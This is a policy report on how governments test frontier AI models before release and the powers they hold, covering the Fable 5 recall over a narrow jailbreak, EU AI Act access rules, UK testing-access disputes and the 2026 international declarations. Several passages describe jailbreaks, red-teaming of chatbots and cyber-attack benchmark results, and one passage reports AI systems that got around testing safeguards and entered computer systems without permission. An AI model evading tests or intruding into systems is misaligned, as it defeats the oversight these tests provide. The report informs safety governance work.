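The letter contained no technical details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

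Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the demonstration, including Anthropic's own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the administration did not publicly explain its reasons at the time. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter.

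Officials may have feared that a method that got past the safeguards once could be extended to more dangerous tasks. That would be a reasonable ground for urgent testing but a weaker one for an immediate recall, because nobody had yet shown that the method produced anything an attacker could not get elsewhere.

Anthropic had cooperated with testers. The US government and UK AISI had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. The company still lost the product three days after launch. Other developers could conclude that cooperating with testers offers little protection.

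#### How the government lifted it

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day.

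Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026). The word "approve" is striking because the United States officially has no approval process.

The episode also led Anthropic to promise designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic said it will also assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. These commitments are formally voluntary, but Anthropic published them on the day the government lifted the controls.

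OpenAI faced pressure too. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*), but it cautioned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026).

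An export order can work within hours and can make companies more willing to accept tests. But it does not itself oblige them to hand over a model, and a developer able to verify nationality could keep serving Americans. It would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Anthropic warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

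In October 2023, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from the Korean War, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety-test results. His order did not give the government access to the models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the most complete set of powers written specifically for AI models. Its AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it, so the Commission may hear about a model well before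 its release.

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. If a developer resists, it can proceed in four steps:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If that information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or through independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
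3. **Require measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Impose a fine (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion.

The European Commission does not have to take every step in order. It can fine a developer for refusing access alone, and *Article 92* requires each access request to mention that penalty. The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026.

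#### What the Commission can see

The Commission prepared to use these powers mainly by adopting *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) on 20 July. Under it, access can include a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. Evaluators can ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it, and may receive every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests. As written, the regulation meets most of the requests that independent evaluators had made of companies for years.

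The regulation also protects developers. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep business secrets confidential. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If it sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning the available evidence points to a breach of the Act. A developer might argue that the Commission gave itself more power in this regulation than the Act allows, and only a court could settle that.

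#### The Code of Practice

The Act sets general duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Under its safety chapter, developers of the riskiest models should have qualified independent evaluators test each model before release, in addition to doing their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator but could not find one.

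Developers who follow the Code must also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to send the full report. The AI Office may therefore receive it after customers have begun using the model.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and has to show the Commission in some other way that it does.

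#### Is access before release guaranteed?

No European rule requires a developer to give a government tester every frontier model before release. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model but does not require it to, and under the Code the developer appoints the outside evaluators. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could cite that exclusion if the Commission asked to test an unfinished model.

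The interim measures, however, suggest that the Commission can act before launch, since a power to keep a model off the market would mean little if it applied only afterward. The Commission's case would probably be strongest once a developer had announced a release date. The developer could still avoid the dispute by launching elsewhere first, in which case Europe would get its test before the European release but after the first release.

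As of early December 2026, no fine under Article 101 was publicly known. The Commission had only had the power to impose such fines for four months, so their absence is weak evidence of how firmly it will use that power.

### California and New York

American states have moved towards requiring disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

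These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from *internal deployment*, the use of a model within the company. These summaries could give officials some information about an unreleased model, but only the developer's own account of it.

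California's SB 53 does not require an outside test or audit. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that fact. If a large developer breaks the law, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

SB 53 solves one problem with voluntary pledges. A company can now face a penalty for ignoring its published framework, or for making a materially misleading statement about its risks, without proof that it deceived consumers. But the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

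New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers much the same companies. It also relies on published frameworks, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, so New York has no direct power to stop a release.

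### China's assessment and filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices. At the end of August 2023, Baidu's Ernie Bot was among the first services to open to the general public after completing the process.

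The company first assesses its own service against a technical standard that lists 31 risks. They include content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", as well as discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The company must also check samples of its training data for illegal material.

The standard sets pass marks for these aims. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must show that at least 90% of the answers in a sample are acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also questioned companies' models directly as part of the filing process.

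These tests differ greatly from those of UK AISI or CAISI because they mainly measure what a service says to ordinary users, especially political content. A model that can break into a company's network could still pass easily, because the standard does not require the long attack simulations that British testers use. European regulators share some of the standard's aims, such as protecting privacy.

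The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can use a powerful model internally without filing. If a service breaks the rules, officials can order corrections, suspend it, or impose penalties under other laws. They can also have foreign services blocked. China therefore has a reliable way to delay a public launch, but it uses that power mainly to control content.

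The table compares these powers with those of the United Kingdom, which tests more openly than any other government but has no law requiring developers to take part.

| Jurisdiction | Access before release required? | Power to stop a release | Penalty | First use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No | No general power; export licensing on a disputed legal basis | Criminal and civil penalties under export law | June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
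| European Union | Not routinely; the Commission can demand access for an evaluation | Yes, including urgent interim measures | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine publicly known by early December 2026 |
| California | No | None in SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | No | None in the RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
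| China | Yes, an assessment and filing for most public chatbots | Yes | Correction orders, suspension and penalties under other laws | August 2023 |
| United Kingdom | No | No power specific to AI models | None for refusing a test | None |

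## Can one country's tests serve the others?

One country's tests can show other governments what a model can do, as long as the tester publishes the results. They are less informative about the model's safeguards, which may work well in English and badly in Swahili. A foreign tester also needs access to the model. In September 2026, according to officials in both countries, the White House asked two American companies to keep new models from UK AISI, the US government's closest partner in testing.

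### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, which did not include UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a House of Commons committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model.

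On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official gave the reason as "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

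The security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might find some in US government systems, and agencies would want to repair those first. But organisations in the United States already had Mythos 5.1, and an attack is unlikely to come from a friendly government's laboratory.

It is less clear which models the request affected. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that UK AISI has publicly confirmed it did not receive. ITPro connected the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI confirmed this. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the request had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is possible only if the White House made the request more than three weeks before Politico's report, and no public account gives the date of the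 request. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, which fits the official's description of the policy only if American agencies had tested the model first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had lifted the block after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* says that spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day, Narayan said in a speech that Britain had worked with the US government and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He chose the word "retain" carefully, since ministers had never confirmed that UK AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the institute was already evaluating "the latest generation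 of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", a Google model.

Neither government has published the terms. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarizing the Telegraph report in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), wrote that the institute will get early access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It is not publicly known whether American agencies must still test each model first, how long before release Britain will receive it, or whether the deal covers Mythos 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that access resumed, because press reports said only that OpenAI and Anthropic received the request. UK AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence, although the institute may have received that model only after its release.

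Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as reported in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain had unusual advantages in this dispute, including the best-funded government tester in the world and a 2024 agreement with Washington to share access to models. A country without them would have found it much harder to get the decision reversed.

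### What the International Network shares

Government testers cooperate mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* explains the new name as a shift from institutional safety frameworks towards comparable ways of measuring AI. Britain became the Network's coordinator when the name changed. The White House later asked companies to withhold models from the British institute, which was then coordinating a network that included the United States.

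Members have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. Small differences in method affected the scores, so two institutes could get different scores for the same model even when they thought they were running the same test.

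Singapore led the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The testers also compared human graders with an AI grader and found that the AI grader's reliability varied by language. A tester who relies on AI grading in an unfamiliar language may therefore miss unsafe answers.

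The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with agents. AISI's summary lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, not to rank models. None of the three exercises was a safety check on a model awaiting release.

In February 2026 the Network published a statement on automated testing, based on a meeting in San Diego two months earlier. UK AISI reported growing agreement on the core principles of evaluation. Members also agreed that evaluators should test AI *systems* as well as models, but they did not agree on how. A system is the finished product, such as a hospital's chatbot, with its own instructions, filters and connections to other software. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains that people encounter the benefits and risks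 of AI through these products. A model that passes every test in London could still give dangerous advice in a badly designed product in Manila.

CAISI (2026) welcomed the statement and said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Other members presumably do the same for their own countries, so the Network's technical guidance is partly negotiated.

The Network completed its first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) that the guidance is for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses. The guidance covers automated tests, which are the easiest to standardise. Members have not yet published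 common guidance for slower work, such as expert attacks on safeguards or studies with human users.

As far as is publicly known, membership of the Network does not give any institute a right to another's models, raw results or classified findings. Before the Network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo urged members to identify the kinds of information they should share (*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Two years later, the more specific promises are still in bilateral agreements. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States includes model access. According to UK AISI's summary, Britain's 2026 agreement with Australia covers best practice and research findings.

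Some of this caution is reasonable, since an unreleased model belongs to its developer and a detailed record of an attack is sensitive. But a government that sees only a summary cannot check whether the tester overlooked something.

### Relying on someone else's inspection

Countries would need to trust each other's tests, as American and European regulators already trust each other's inspections of medicine factories. That trust means they don't both have to send inspectors to the same plant. The two sides first agreed to this in 1998, but the agreement did not take full effect because they had not finished checking each other's inspectors. They revised it in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration then assessed each EU country's inspection agency, and finished in July 2019.

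Even this arrangement covers only whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice. Each side still decides for itself whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell, and either can still inspect a factory itself. The 2017 version initially left out vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma.

AI testers lack most of what made the agreement possible. Drug inspectors have an established standard to compare a factory with and a legal right to enter it, whereas the British and American testers have only the access a developer agrees to give. A factory may also operate for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months. Governments could more realistically start by recognising each other's results on a few specific tests, such as a standard simulated attack.

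Relying on another country's inspector can be dangerous if that inspector is not independent enough. Regulators around the world largely relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, but the agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the European regulator did its own review before allowing the aircraft to fly again.

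In AI, independence is a problem for both the American and British testing bodies. The American centre answers to officials who want American companies to win. Britain has no major frontier developer to protect, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes. That removes one conflict of interest, but UK AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for its access. The British government also wants to use the institute's reputation to lead international talks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" and plans to make AI the main focus of its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

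A foreign government also needs to know how the tester reached its conclusion. A finding of "no serious concern" means little unless the government knows which version of the model was tested, how many attempts the tester made, what the computing budget was, and whether the safeguards were on. The computing budget alone can change a score substantially, so two honest testers could easily reach very different conclusions. UK AISI often publishes these details. The American review framework is confidential, and Axios noted that this leaves allies guessing how the government plans to carry it out.

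Test results on a model's dangerous abilities are much easier for other countries to reuse than results on its safeguards. If a model can write a working attack on a common web browser, it can do so wherever the browser runs, so a second country gains little by repeating the test. But a safeguard that blocks a request in English may fail to block it in Telugu, and a local company may have built its product without that safeguard. It would probably be most efficient for a few well-equipped institutes to measure dangerous abilities while other countries test safeguards in their own languages and in the products their citizens use.

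### Countries without a tester

The Network's nine individual countries and the European Union together represent 35 of the UN's 193 member states. The other 158 are not represented, although some, including India, have set up their own AI safety bodies. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no Latin American members.

Most of these countries would struggle to copy UK AISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes it as a model for other governments, with former employees of OpenAI and Google on its staff. The article shows four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they attacked it with an algorithm of their own. The institute's budget is about $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's comparison with the American centre. A poorer country that found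 the money would still have to compete with AI companies for staff, and would have little to offer those companies in return for early access to their models.

A country could do useful testing after release for much less than pre-release testing would cost. Once a product is on sale, a small team at a university or regulator can test it in local languages through an ordinary account, with no special agreement. It could check whether a health chatbot translates drug names correctly, or whether a model that refuses to help with fraud in English will help with it in Amharic. These tests would not reveal a danger before release, but they would find problems that a tester in London or Washington has little reason to look for.

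These countries get advance warning only if the larger institutes choose to give it. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a British minister promised to share UK AISI's research "with our allies". Other countries have no such promise and may learn of a serious finding only if the institute publishes it.

### Models that governments test only after release

Even the best-connected testers have no early access to some important models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the American review framework applies only to closed models, which stay under their developers' control, so it excludes open-weight models, including American ones. No Chinese developer is publicly known to give UK AISI or the American centre its models before release.

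The two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how little time this can leave. Moonshot launched the model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. CAISI (2026) reports that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a selection of cyber tests.

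ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

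CAISI described this performance as significantly below the frontier. That is right about ability, but the gap in practical risk may be smaller than the scores suggest. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so an attacker can run the model as often as their computers allow. If its true success rate is 10%, 20 independent attempts would give about an 88% chance of at least one success against a similarly weak network.

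Because the model was already available, the British and American governments could run this test without Moonshot's permission but could not make their findings a condition of its launch. Two months later, they were in dispute over access to American models.

Tests of closed models can partly make up for the lack of early access to open ones. UK AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models had similar cyber abilities to closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A published result for a closed model is therefore an early warning about what anyone may soon be able to download. The institute reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed it in July, so a government that acted on the April report had about three months to get its hospitals and utilities to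 repair their networks.

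## Where does agreement between governments stop?

Nearly all governments will support a shared account of the science, and a smaller group is working on common ways to test models. Few will give another country's testers access to unreleased models. Outside the European Union, no group of states is known to have given a common body the power to check a developer's claims or stop a release.

In September 2026, leaders from 20 states and the European Commission published the Call for Control, which asks for mandatory testing before release. In November, six states and ten companies signed the milder Paris Call. The United States and China signed neither, although their companies build most frontier models.

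The table compares these declarations with the main summits and UN meetings since Bletchley. None of them created a legal duty.

| Text or meeting | Signatories | Notable absences | Scientific assessment | Access or testing before release | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU pledged to set up testing institutes | China | Interim Safety Report | A network of institutes, with no right of access | No |
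| Paris summit, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | US, UK | Support for a UN panel | Not mentioned | No |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | None of the leading AI states | Ministers discussed the Safety Report | No concrete commitment | No |
| G7 meeting, Évian, June 2026 | Leaders met heads of AI companies | China is not a G7 member | None known | No commitment known | No |
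| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | A meeting for all UN members | Not applicable | UN Panel's first report | The Secretary-General called for common evaluation methods | No |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission | US, China, UK, France, India, Japan | Scientific capacity for every region | Mandatory testing and independent evaluation | No |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 6 states, 10 companies and 4 civil society groups | US, China, UK, Google, Meta | Public repository of test findings | Developers help independent experts to evaluate models | No |

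### The summits after Bletchley

The Seoul summit in May 2024 developed the testing plan that a minority of governments had backed at Bletchley. According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, ten countries and the EU pledged to set up AI safety institutes and a network to link them. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada then launched institutes, and the EU gave the role to its AI Office. China attended but did not join the pledge. Two Chinese companies signed the separate company commitments, so Beijing apparently did not object to its developers making their own safety promises.

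France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. The closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its list of signatories, deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and help for developing countries. On safety, the signatories commended the earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised more work on transparency and the reliability of information. They didn't mention testing before release or the Safety Report, whose first full edition had come out the month before. They also reaffirmed their plans for the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue.

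Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported that China had signed the declaration but the United States and Britain had not. The two governments gave very different reasons. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that he wanted "pro-growth AI policies" to take priority over safety. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, quoted a British spokesperson as saying that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance".

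Vance's argument applies poorly to the Paris statement, which regulated almost nothing. Olson thought the real American motive was probably fear of Chinese competition. She wanted the summit to turn the companies' promises into a requirement to test new systems and share the results. Britain's explanation was more reasonable, but Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, told the BBC that by refusing to sign, the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on AI safety.

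The declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, attracted more support. More than 80 countries endorsed it, this time including the United States. AFP reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, which probably made it easier to sign. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI.

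Consensus also weakened at the UN. The General Assembly adopted the UN Panel's terms without a vote, but six months later it had to vote to appoint the members. The panel no longer had every state's consent, even though it has no power to make rules.

In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, met at Évian in France. President Emmanuel Macron called there for stronger international regulation of AI, according to dpa's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). Political leaders and the heads of AI companies also discussed the subject at the meeting on 17 June. The Paris Call later credited the Évian meeting with preparing the ground for cooperation, but the meeting is not known to have produced a shared duty to test models.

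### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
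2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing arrangements and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

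The word "mandatory" makes the first request the strongest statement on testing that so many governments had signed. But the leaders addressed it to companies, and only a legislature or regulator can make testing legally mandatory. The Call does not explicitly ask any government to do so. A developer could claim to meet the request with an internal rule it could later change.

In their third request, the signatories ask UN members to "explore" an institution that could convene states when a model became dangerous. The Call sets no deadline for deciding and does not suggest that the institution could order a developer to do anything.

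The 21 September list of signatories to the Call has 22 names but represents 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The news agency dpa-AFX reported 22 countries, probably because it counted names. The Call remained open to other leaders, so any later total should be dated.

The 20 states include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. This coalition is broader than the one behind the Bletchley testing statement, but it has less influence over the leading developers. Of the ten countries on the testing statement, only Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore were on the Call's list. The United States and Britain, which have the most experienced testers, were missing.

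Most of the companies whose models the signatories wanted tested were therefore based in countries that had not signed. The European Commission can already enforce the AI Act against foreign developers that sell in Europe, but the other signatories would need laws of their own. If a small country threatened to block an untested model, the developer might withhold the model rather than submit it for testing.

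Two days later the UN Security Council took up the subject. France held the presidency that month, and the Council's 15 members heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, warned that frontier models had developed abilities nobody had anticipated. The meeting was a briefing, although the Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member unless the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France vetoes them.

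### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 participants, many of them by video. Six states signed the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had also signed the Call for Control in September. The other 15 states that signed the Call did not sign the declaration.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists the ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups signed, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, although all three had signed Trump's White House Accord six weeks earlier. Microsoft signed the Paris call but had not signed the Accord.

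Several governments took part without signing. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) names leaders from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among the participants. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that the list included no official EU representatives. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* counted Japan among the first endorsers, but Japan is not on the Canadian government's list.

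Macron described the result more generously, writing, "We secured commitments from everyone on three priorities" (translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). Everyone in the meeting may have supported his priorities in general terms, but a government that declines to sign a text has made a weaker commitment than one that signs.

#### What the signatories promised

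Under the first commitment, governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will focus on loss of control and on misuse for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories expect the International Network to help make test methods and results comparable between countries.

They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include attack protocols, testing tools, risk assessments and stress test results. This is probably the most useful promise in the Paris Call. A health ministry without its own testers could use the repository to compare two models before buying either, which it can't easily do when each company reports different tests. But if developers decide which findings are sensitive,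 the repository may end up with mostly reassuring results.

The second commitment covers responsibility. According to ABC Color, developers will publicly report their models' known abilities, limits and risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and strengthen internal oversight. They will also set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

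Third, the signatories promised to improve early-warning systems and the reporting of serious incidents, and will study whether to create a new international mechanism for this. Governments also plan to provide secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could help outsiders learn about dangerous models that a company uses only internally, since a worried employee may be the only source.

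Each state kept control over its own safety standards. The signatories promised "strict compliance" with standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. In the European Union, this refers to an existing body of law, but no federal law in the United States requires safety tests of frontier models, so the promise could require little of OpenAI and Anthropic there.

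#### One word in two versions

The official English texts of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on verification, the subject that divides governments most. The French presidency's version describes an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada published the same sentence without "verification".

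*Verification* means checking that a company or state has kept a promise without relying on its own account. Transparency alone is not enough. A developer can publish a report saying it tested a model for three weeks, but someone has to examine the test records to know whether it did.

It is unclear which version the signatories approved, or whether the difference is only an editing mistake. The difference may matter little, because the word appears in a description of the day's discussions, not in one of the three commitments. But a signatory that objected to outside checks could still cite the Canadian text as evidence that it never called them urgent.

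#### Does the Paris Call have any force?

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a research and advocacy group, complained that the Paris Call "lacks teeth". Stanciuc also points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. In this respect the Call is weaker than the company commitments made in Seoul in 2024, which at least required each developer to set its own limits.

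Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made a similar criticism. He told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement", but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the Élysée's announcement. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned how effective the commitments could be without the United States and China.

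Macron is not known to have answered CeSIA directly. But in an interview with the newspaper Les Echos, he presented the week's work as the beginning of regulation for frontier AI. He said Europe would regulate and push "the Americans, the Canadians, and the others" to do the same, as reported in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

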